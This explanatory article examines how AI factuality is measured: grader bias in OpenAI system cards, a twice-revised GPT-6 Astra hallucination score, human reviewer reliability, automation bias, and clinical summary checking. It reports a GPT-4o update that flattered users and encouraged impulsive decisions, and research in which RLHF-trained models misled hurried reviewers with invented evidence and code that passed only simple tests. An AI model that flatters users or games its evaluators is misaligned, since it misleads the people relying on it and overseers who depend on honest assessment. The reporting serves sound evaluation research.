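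Real graders usually do much better than the worst case, so gpt-5-thinking probably made fewer errors than o3. The size of the improvement is less certain. If the grader caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 3% of correct claims for both models, the true error rates would be about 12.6% for o3 and 1.9% for gpt-5-thinking, a reduction of 85% instead of the published 65%. If the grader was more lenient towards GPT-5's style of writing, the true reduction could be smaller than 65%. Separate human labels for each model would help settle this.

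### o3 as grader and contestant

For a second test, OpenAI used the two-step check with o3 on prompts from FActScore and LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. In the first step, o3 listed only the claims relevant to the prompt. This removes credit for true but off-topic padding, but it may also drop relevant claims, as SAFE's relevance check did. In the second step, o3 received the original prompt and the whole answer along with each batch of ten claims. That helps it identify what a claim refers to, but surrounding text can also sway a grader, as Niwa and colleagues found with small models.

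gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in this test, whether or not the models could browse the web while answering. Here o3 was judging its own answers as well as those of its successor. If it tends to accept its own mistakes, its measured error rate is too low and GPT-5's real lead is larger. If it marks a correct answer false because the fact is unfamiliar, that probably also hurts the newer model more. The likely biases therefore run against OpenAI's conclusion, which makes the direction of the result more believable.

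The same company trained both models, and a false belief they share would pass unless the browsing tool found evidence against it. OpenAI describes a comparison with human reviewers for the first grader, but not for this one.

### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI later used harder material in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), drawing on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. After removing identifying details, OpenAI measures whether the new model's responses contain any error and whether they repeat the one the user reported.

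GPT-5.6 was probably not the first model to face such a test. According to *Public evidence library*, a collection of sourced claims, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on user-flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. Both figures are based on claims, while the main figure in the GPT-5.6 card is based on responses.

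GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, but it repeated the reported errors significantly less often. The two results can differ because a model may correct the reported mistake and make a new one in the same response. In September, OpenAI found clear improvements on both measures for GPT-6 Astra, especially at settings where the model does little reasoning before it answers. OpenAI was still using the test in October, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

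#### Why these are not everyday error rates

OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, and it warns that their error rates should be much higher than those in ordinary use. A rate of 20% on this test would not mean that one in five ChatGPT responses contains an error.

The selection can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong, but both miss only ten of the same questions. If a test contains only the 100 questions the old model got wrong, and each model repeats its earlier answers, the old one fails all 100 and the new one fails ten, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Real models share more errors than this and their answers vary between attempts, so the effect should be smaller. Its size depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from the model used for comparison, a number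 OpenAI does not disclose.

Users also flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar drug is unlikely to spot a wrong dose, and that conversation won't enter the test unless someone finds the error later. The collection is therefore better evidence about errors that users can recognise than about those that mislead them.

Length affects the first measure too. A response with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error, so a new model can improve its rate by writing less. This matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers on HealthBench, a test of health advice, were about a quarter shorter than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length but describes no such adjustment for hallucinations.

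Flagged conversations are still useful test material. They come from real use, and they contain enough errors that false alarms make up a smaller share of a grader's flags. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, about 87% of its flags are correct when 30% of claims are wrong, compared with 14% when only 1% are wrong.

In the hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards, OpenAI does not describe the grading, name the grader or report any comparison with human judgements. The GPT-5 card included more information about the grader a year earlier.

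### A published rate that changed twice

The lack of detail became a practical problem when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the hallucination rates had changed twice. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Version of the post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap | Relative reduction |
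|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 7.4 points | 79% |
| September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |

Astra was well ahead in every version. But a company advertising the relative reduction could have claimed about two-thirds fewer errors in one version and about four-fifths fewer in another, even though the gap in percentage points had narrowed.

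OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. It also said it had made fixes to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. Variation of that size matters little on a test where models score between 40% and 60%, but it is about as large as a hallucination rate of 4.2%.

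Both models' rates fell and then returned to exactly their earlier values, so a change in the test or its grading seems more likely than a change in either model. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common and can come from the grader, which may give different grades to the same answer. Chen wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

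Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and left out even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't work out how much of a change could be due to chance. A rate of 4.2% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points with 500 responses and 0.6 points with 5,000.

It is also unclear from Forlini's article which of the card's two measures, if either, the 4.2% represents. It can't be compared with the 4.4% of wrong claims implied for gpt-5-thinking in 2025, because that figure is for claims in ordinary conversations.

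### Ordinary traffic and a weak judge

OpenAI also uses a method it calls deployment simulation, which starts from ordinary conversations. For the GPT-5.6 card, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow the company to use their data, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final response to each. Automated judges then labelled the responses for kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 and compared the two sets of labels.

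The method avoids the bias of a test built from complaints, but the problems it looks for are rare. OpenAI did not consider the increases it measured particularly high-risk, because the overall rate of fabricated facts was very low and the judge for that category "is known to have lower precision". Precision here is the share of a judge's flags that are correct, and the card gives no figure for it.

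An imprecise judge makes a measured increase harder to interpret, but it does not make a real increase less likely. Suppose a judge flags 20 of every 100,000 responses from the old model, 15 of them wrongly, and 26 of every 100,000 from the new model. The six extra flags might all be false alarms. If they are all correct, the number of real fabrications has more than doubled, from five to 11. Someone would have to read the flagged responses to find out, which would not take long with so few.

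OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was by comparing simulated GPT-5.5 responses with the model's real ones. The rates of misbehaviour typically differed by a factor of 1.5. This comparison does not test whether the judges are right, because judges label both sets of responses. OpenAI also did not adjust its significance tests for the number of categories. At the threshold it used, about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.

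If AI companies had people check a random sample of ordinary responses, and published the sample with its size and the grader's mistakes, that would fill much of the gap left by the flagged conversations and the simulation.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind built more protection against a biased grader into its FACTS benchmarks. The original FACTS Grounding benchmark, from December 2024, used three judges from three companies: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first disqualified responses that did not properly address the request, then judged whether the supplied document fully supported each remaining response. The final score was the average of the judges' scores.

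Using several judges was meant to limit the advantage a model gets when a judge from its own family grades it. If one of the three judges favours models from its family by six points, their average score rises by only two. But if all three judges have this bias to the same degree, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gain two points, while models from companies without a judge gain nothing. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that all three judges make.

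Google DeepMind tested the judges against human ratings it had set aside, both to choose the best wording for the judges' instructions and to confirm that the judges agreed with people. Doing this before scoring means the results can be used to improve the grader. But if the same ratings serve both purposes, the reported agreement will be a little too high, because the wording was chosen partly for how well it happened to suit those examples.

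The company also released about half of the examples, which lets outsiders rerun part of the benchmark, and kept the rest private so that developers could not train on them. In the expanded FACTS benchmark of 2025, Cheng and colleagues replaced the judges with better ones, so a model's score can change between versions even if its answers stay the same. FACTS is easier to scrutinise than an internal test, but its Grounding part is also easier to grade, because the judge has the relevant document and needn't search for evidence.

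*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for factual hallucinations and input hallucinations, which concern the material a model is given. Other tests cover whether the model resists false premises and whether it gives in when a user pushes back. The model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly all of these measures.

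Anthropic's definition of honesty includes expressing uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A count of errors can't show whether a model answers more questions correctly or only declines more often. Separate measures of correct and declined answers can show this, but they don't establish that the grader used for each measure is accurate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already learned from a faulty update what can happen when good test results outweigh human doubts, though the problem was flattery rather than factual error. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*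 (2025), in early May.

By that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. People sometimes prefer an agreeable response to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

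Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out a model by talking to it, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it.

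The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's vague unease. It chose to rely on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision. The automated tests may have been accurate, but none of them measured the quality that had changed. The user trial was misleading on this point because it measured whether people liked the model, and a model that flatters people can do well on that measure.

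The testers' record was also mixed, since they sensed a problem but did not identify it. A company that blocked every release over a vague objection would block many good ones, but the testers' doubts could have prompted someone to collect a few hundred responses and check them for flattery before the release instead of after it.

OpenAI first adjusted the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and then restored an earlier version of the model. In the GPT-5 card, it notes that system prompts are easy to change but have less effect than further training. It also promised changes to its release process:

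- Problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination and deception as well as personality, can block a release even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing carry more weight in the decision.
- Some users can volunteer to try a model and give feedback before its general release.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.

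The first of these rules applies directly to factuality scores. A tester who finds serious false statements in a new model's answers can delay its release even if the average error rate has fallen. OpenAI has not published how often this has happened.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. A fixed set can miss behaviour that appears only in real use, as the April tests had, so OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early user trials. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The April trial had instead measured how much people liked the model.

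## How reliable is human review?

Tests of a grader and the formulas that correct its average score both rely on the human labels being correct. If reviewers misjudge 10% of claims, a perfect grader will agree with them only 90% of the time. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the reviewers will look more accurate than it is.

### Agreement and correctness

Reviewers who agree with each other can all be wrong in the same way. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, while another fails it because anyone relying on it would miss the deadline. If the instructions mentioned only accuracy, five reviewers might all pass the answer despite the missing deadline.

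More than half of 284 papers on evaluating long machine-written texts did not report whether the reviewers agreed, according to an analysis Tallam cites. Fewer than a third explained how the researchers resolved disagreements.

A grader's apparent accuracy can also depend on who checks it. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had two annotators each label a different set of about 100 claims. The grader, GPT-5.2, matched one annotator on 94.1% of claims and the other on 82.4%. It flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, which the researchers attribute to the model's stricter treatment of overstatement. Differences between the two sets of claims may also explain some of the gap. In a trial on 49 shared claims, the annotators had agreed 87.8% of the time.

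Reviewers may agree more because they are unsure of themselves. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a second specialist from a slightly different field often deferred to the first. This deference raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Reviewers with three minutes

Paid reviewers of AI answers often work quickly, and training can produce answers that are suited to pass a quick check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases the reward on people's approval.

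In the reading task, a small Llama-2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage but didn't have time to read all of it, since it ran to about 5,000 words and word fragments. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. For each task, the reviewers assessed answers to 250 questions, written by the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

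| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

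Approval rose in all three experiments, but the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first, reviewers did worse than chance. Reviewers used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could be wrong even when it passed every test a reviewer wrote.

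Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on automated tests instead of human judgments. A pilot had shown that reviewers relied on a few simple tests, so programs earned the reward by passing the two simplest available. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding what a hurried reviewer would approve. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show how reviewers with more time and expertise would have done.

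### Specialists with time and sources

Huang and colleagues gave their reviewers much better conditions. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, had AI systems produce reports on them, and picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students could consult the scientific literature and earned full pay only if they passed a hidden test.

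The test consisted of 143 claims with known answers, mixed in with the other claims. The researchers had created 120 false ones by altering real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.

Working alone, the specialists labelled 87 of the 143 test claims correctly, or 60.8%. Because 120 of the claims were false, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the false claims, depending on how many true ones they mislabelled. They had also reported high confidence. The 60.8% isn't an estimate of their accuracy on a normal report, because a far larger share of the test claims were false. In the rest of the benchmark's test set, 27% of claims were unsupported.

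Huang and colleagues then let graders challenge the labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A specialist labels each claim.
2. A grader checks the same claims and, where it disagrees, submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, in this case the same specialist, compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the grader's is stronger.
4. The researchers score the grader against the revised labels.

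The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first audit. It reached 85.3% and then 90.9% as stronger graders made the challenges.

In the first audit, the grader labeled 104 of the 143 claims correctly. The specialists had mislabeled 40 of those 104, and they accepted the grader's correction on 32. Of the 23 claims that only the specialists had labeled correctly, the grader led them to change four to incorrect labels. This left 115 correct labels, more than either the grader or the specialists had produced alone. Both had mislabeled the other 16 claims, and those labels stayed wrong.

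Some of the improvement may have come from reviewing the claims again rather than from the grader's help. The specialists rechecked the same claims in each round, and no comparison group did so without a grader. The three audits together took only about a third of the specialists' time, and the initial labelling took the rest.

Scoring a grader against labels it helped revise is also risky. Two of the three challengers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's own grader. On the final labels, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% and VeriScore 52.5%. Part of that gap could reflect DeepFact-Eval's influence on the labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can fit a benchmark to a grader's tendencies, and they plan a new expert audit whenever revisions change more than 5% of the verdicts.

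A blind check gives better evidence that the grader can correct human labels. The grader, DeepFact-Eval, disagreed with 90 of 200 labels in the ExpertQA dataset. Specialists re-examined 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict and agreed with the grader on 28. They didn't re-examine claims on which the grader and the dataset agreed.

### Labels suggested by a model

The DeepFact specialists made their own judgements before they saw a grader's. Many projects instead save effort by having people approve or correct labels that a model has suggested. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this practice in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics.

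In one study, 410 crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers had no help, and others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either listed under the excerpt or already highlighted on the form.

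The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. People were more confident with suggestions, but no faster.

The researchers then scored the same set of GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the community. The label for basing vaccine decisions on data appeared on four excerpts in the unaided set and 19 in the assisted set.

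Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Both studies involved themes and topics, which are more open to interpretation than facts, and some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. But scoring a model against labels it has influenced doesn't measure its accuracy independently.

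Anchored labels also weaken the statistical corrections for a grader's bias. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, the grader flagged 52 of 400 claims and people found 43 errors, a difference of 2.25 percentage points. Suppose the grader had wrongly flagged 18 claims and missed nine errors. If the reviewers had seen its verdicts first and accepted half of each kind of mistake, the measured difference would have been about 1.1 points, and the correction would have been half as large as it should be.

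### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

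Those suggestions concerned images, while *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) covers people checking AI-written text. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 162 members of the public to judge answers to questions about three popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

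| Help available | Seconds per judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 91% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 84% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 98% | about 40% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with the explanations were significantly worse at catching errors. This was not apparent from overall accuracy because most answers were correct.

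The test's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Participants expected a second AI to check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer. Despite this instruction, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Explanations that gave arguments both for and against an answer might mislead people less. Professional reviewers might also be more careful than people paid $12 an hour to judge articles they had no stake in.

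For answers about places and technologies, people were about equally accurate whether they had the full article, selected paragraphs, or explanations. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with selected paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Dividing the work between people and a grader

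People can improve on an automated grader that is more accurate than they are if they judge the cases that are hardest for it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. Their grader searched the web, quoted evidence and judged each sentence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers and 80.6% for their majority vote.

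The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which the grader was least confident. On these, the grader was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the grader's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain equals the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those cases:

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

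A developer could design a similar split as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the material and collect careful reference labels. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.
2. Measure the grader's confidence. Jain and colleagues ran theirs 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common verdict.
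3. Have the people who will do the routine reviews judge the same sample without help, and compare their accuracy with the grader's at each level of confidence.
4. Choose the confidence threshold below which cases go to people, then test it on new data. Jain and colleagues chose and tested their threshold on the same sentences, so their gain may be slightly too high.
5. Test different kinds of help on the cases that people will receive. Help that works on easy cases may mislead them on hard ones.
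6. Keep sending people a random sample of the confident cases, and repeat the measurements when the grader or the reviewers change.

The random sample matters because a grader can be wrong even when it is confident. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the grader made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences it did not send to reviewers. Even perfect reviewers could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

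#### What to show the reviewers

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help at all. These are the results for individual reviewers on the 280 difficult sentences:

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy when the grader was right | Accuracy when the grader was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

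The 45% is calculated from overall accuracy. Only one kind of help, search results with quoted evidence, significantly improved accuracy overall. Adding the grader's reasoning and verdict helped most when the grader was right, but caused over-reliance when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. This happened even though reviewers had seen warnings that the help could be misleading. In a separate test, a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

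A verdict alone did not cause a statistically significant drop, though the result was close to significant. Showing two opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because reviewers had so much to read. Search results without selected quotes made little difference.

In a further round, the majority vote of reviewers who saw quoted evidence was 84.5% accurate on the difficult sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of these reviewers had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a later experiment, individual reviewers working without assistance scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quoted evidence no longer helped reviewers, and seeing the grader's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

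#### A harder test

The benefit nearly disappeared in a follow-up on more varied tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people to answer questions on subjects including science, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority human answer was correct on 49.9%. Splitting the questions between the model and people by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, 0.4 points more than the model alone, but the study was too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

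People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even sending exactly those questions to people could have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but the change on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant. The researchers call this over-reliance, although people did no worse on those questions than without help. The participants were not specialists, and experts might have done better on the scientific questions.

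### What makes a review independent evidence

Before they start, reviewers need a written standard that defines an error. It should cover serious omissions, exaggeration and partly supported sentences, since careful people can disagree about all of these. A trial on a small batch will show where the wording is unclear. Tallam recommends updating the standard and rechecking earlier batches if it turns out to have missed something, such as an application deadline.

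Reviewers also need the sources and enough time to use them. A few quoted passages may be enough to check a place name, but checking a summary may require the whole document. Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim in a research report could take hours to check. A published review should therefore report the reviewers' qualifications, how long they spent, and what they could consult. Including some claims with known answers makes it possible to measure the reviewers' accuracy directly, rather than inferring it from their agreement or confidence.

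Reviewers should record a verdict before they see the grader's. They can then look at the grader's evidence and change their minds, as the DeepFact specialists did, but the project should keep both verdicts, because the first is an independent judgment and the second may be closer to the truth. If the revised labels will be used to score the grader, someone who doesn't know which verdict came from the grader should settle the disputes.

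The rule for resolving disagreements should also be set before the review begins. A majority vote can correct one person's slip, but not a mistake that most reviewers share. An adjudicator can compare the evidence and find out whether someone missed a fact, the standard was unclear or the claim was too vague to judge. Vague claims need their own label, because forcing them into "true" or "false" makes the reference labels look more certain than they are. The adjudicator should also check some claims on which everyone agreed, because the specialist and the grader can both be wrong, as they were on 16 of DeepFact's test claims.

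## Can a score replace a clinician's check?

In medicine, one wrong sentence can injure someone even if the rest of the document is correct. A discharge summary, the document a hospital prepares when a patient goes home, might contain 30 claims, and a doctor who has never met the patient may act on any of them. If 29 are right and the other gives ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner, the summary's precision is 97%.

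An average hallucination rate does not show how serious the errors are. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers summaries of reports on thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a brain artery. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%, and 45% of the hallucinations concerned whether the vessel was on the left or right. An error about the side counted no more towards the rate than a wrong procedure time.

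Precision also doesn't measure omissions. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can still score 100%. The recall term in F1@K doesn't solve this, because any supported claim counts towards K, whether or not the next doctor needs it.

A true statement can still be bad advice for a particular patient. "Ibuprofen relieves knee pain" is easy to support from the web, but it is dangerous advice for someone with kidney failure. A grader that searches only the web can't detect the problem, because the web doesn't contain the patient's medical history.

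### Inventions and omissions in consultation notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors labeled omissions as well as the severity of errors. The 18 experiments, of 25 notes each, mostly compared ways of prompting GPT-4 to write a note from the transcript of a mock consultation with a family doctor. Two doctors from a pool of 50 reviewed each note, checking whether the transcript supported every sentence and whether the note left out anything clinically relevant. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

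| Type of error | Sentences checked | Errors | Error rate | Major errors | Share that were major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 12,999 in notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 | 44% |
| Omitted content | 49,590 in transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 | 17% |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that inventions were more likely to be serious than omissions, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of major errors. A grader that checked only the sentences in the notes could have found at most the other 23%.

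The rate per sentence also understates the problem for a patient. There was about one major invention for every five notes and about two major omissions for every three notes. Some of the inventions negated something relevant from the consultation, and a reader who wasn't there would struggle to spot these.

The pooled rates don't describe any one system. Of the 84 major inventions, 25 came from one experiment, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. One of the two best prompts produced one major invention and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major inventions and no major omissions.

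When minor errors are included, the prompt that produced no major omissions averaged about 0.1 inventions and two omissions per note. Clinicians' notes are not a perfect standard either. An earlier study found about one error and four omissions per human-written note. Asgari and colleagues' own comparison found slightly more inventions in clinicians' notes than in the model's, but fewer omissions.

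Twenty-five notes are too few to establish that a prompt is safe. Even with no major omissions among them, the true rate of such omissions could be as high as 11% of notes. The researchers also revised their prompts after seeing the errors on the same consultations, so notes from new consultations would probably contain more errors. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells note-writing software.

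The team assessed the major errors with a method used to certify medical devices, though using it does not amount to a regulator's approval. The method combines the likelihood of an error with the harm it could cause, rated on a scale from inconvenience to the deaths of several people. A factuality score could supply only the likelihood, so someone with clinical knowledge still has to judge the harm.

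*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies. Only one analysed risks to patients, and only two tested a system on data from outside the institution or population used to develop it. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, and the lowest is the same as Asgari and colleagues' figure.

### Checking a summary against the patient's record

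A grader with access to the patient's record can check claims that a web search can't. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe one built at Stanford. VeriFact splits both the summary and the patient's earlier notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 from the record, and a Llama 3.1 70B model gives one of three labels:

- **Supported:** the record fully backs the statement.
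- **Not supported:** the record contradicts the statement or backs only part of it.
- **Not addressed:** the record doesn't mention it.

The test used 100 patients who had been in intensive care at a Boston hospital. Each had two summaries of the hospital stay, one by the original clinician and one by the Llama model. The researchers divided every summary into whole sentences and, separately, into single claims. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 resulting statements, and the majority label became the reference. Other physicians settled the cases where all three disagreed.

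| Unit in machine-written summaries | Clinicians' agreement with one another | VeriFact's agreement with the reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts, but they compare VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences with clinicians' 88.5% for claims. The later journal version raised VeriFact's figure to 93.2%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*.

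The two columns also aren't directly comparable, because a majority label is easier to match than one colleague's opinion. If clinicians make independent mistakes on a yes-or-no label and agree with one another 88.5% of the time, each would match the majority of three others about 93% of the time, above VeriFact's 88.8% on claims. For sentences, the same calculation gives 90%, below VeriFact's 92.7%. So VeriFact is probably close to a single clinician, but this comparison doesn't establish that it is better. Its figures also come from the best of 72 combinations of settings, chosen using the same labels.

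Agreement was much lower on possible errors. When at least one clinician labelled a statement in a machine-written summary "not supported", clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. The figure is lower because it covers only statements with at least one objection. When three clinicians split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, or about 33%, so most of these statements probably had a two-to-one split. A majority vote then overrules the third clinician, who may be the only one to have found the note that contradicts the statement.

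#### Where VeriFact fails

VeriFact's labels can depend on the order of the evidence. One statement attributed a patient's altered mental state to taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The retrieved evidence included a nurse's note about the Ambien and two doctors' notes that attributed the patient's condition to infection. The model labelled the statement "not supported" when the evidence was sorted by relevance but "supported" when it was sorted by date. For the second label, it cited the nurse's note, which doesn't mention a cause. Across all claims, the order changed agreement by only a few points, so such reversals barely show in the average.

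The grader's instructions can contain medical mistakes too. One example in the prompt describes an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 6.8% as within the normal range, although doctors usually diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or higher.

Retrieval had a larger effect. In the best setup for claims, agreement rose from 70.9% with five retrieved statements to 88.8% with 50, and had not levelled off. A hospital with longer records may need to retrieve more.

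VeriFact did worse on summaries written by people. Even when the researchers merged the two negative labels, VeriFact matched the reference on only 79.2% of claims. Clinicians know things from conversations and other departments that were missing from these records. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) note in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* that the data lack emergency department and outpatient notes, for example. If a doctor corrects a draft by adding something the patient said at the bedside, VeriFact may flag the correction.

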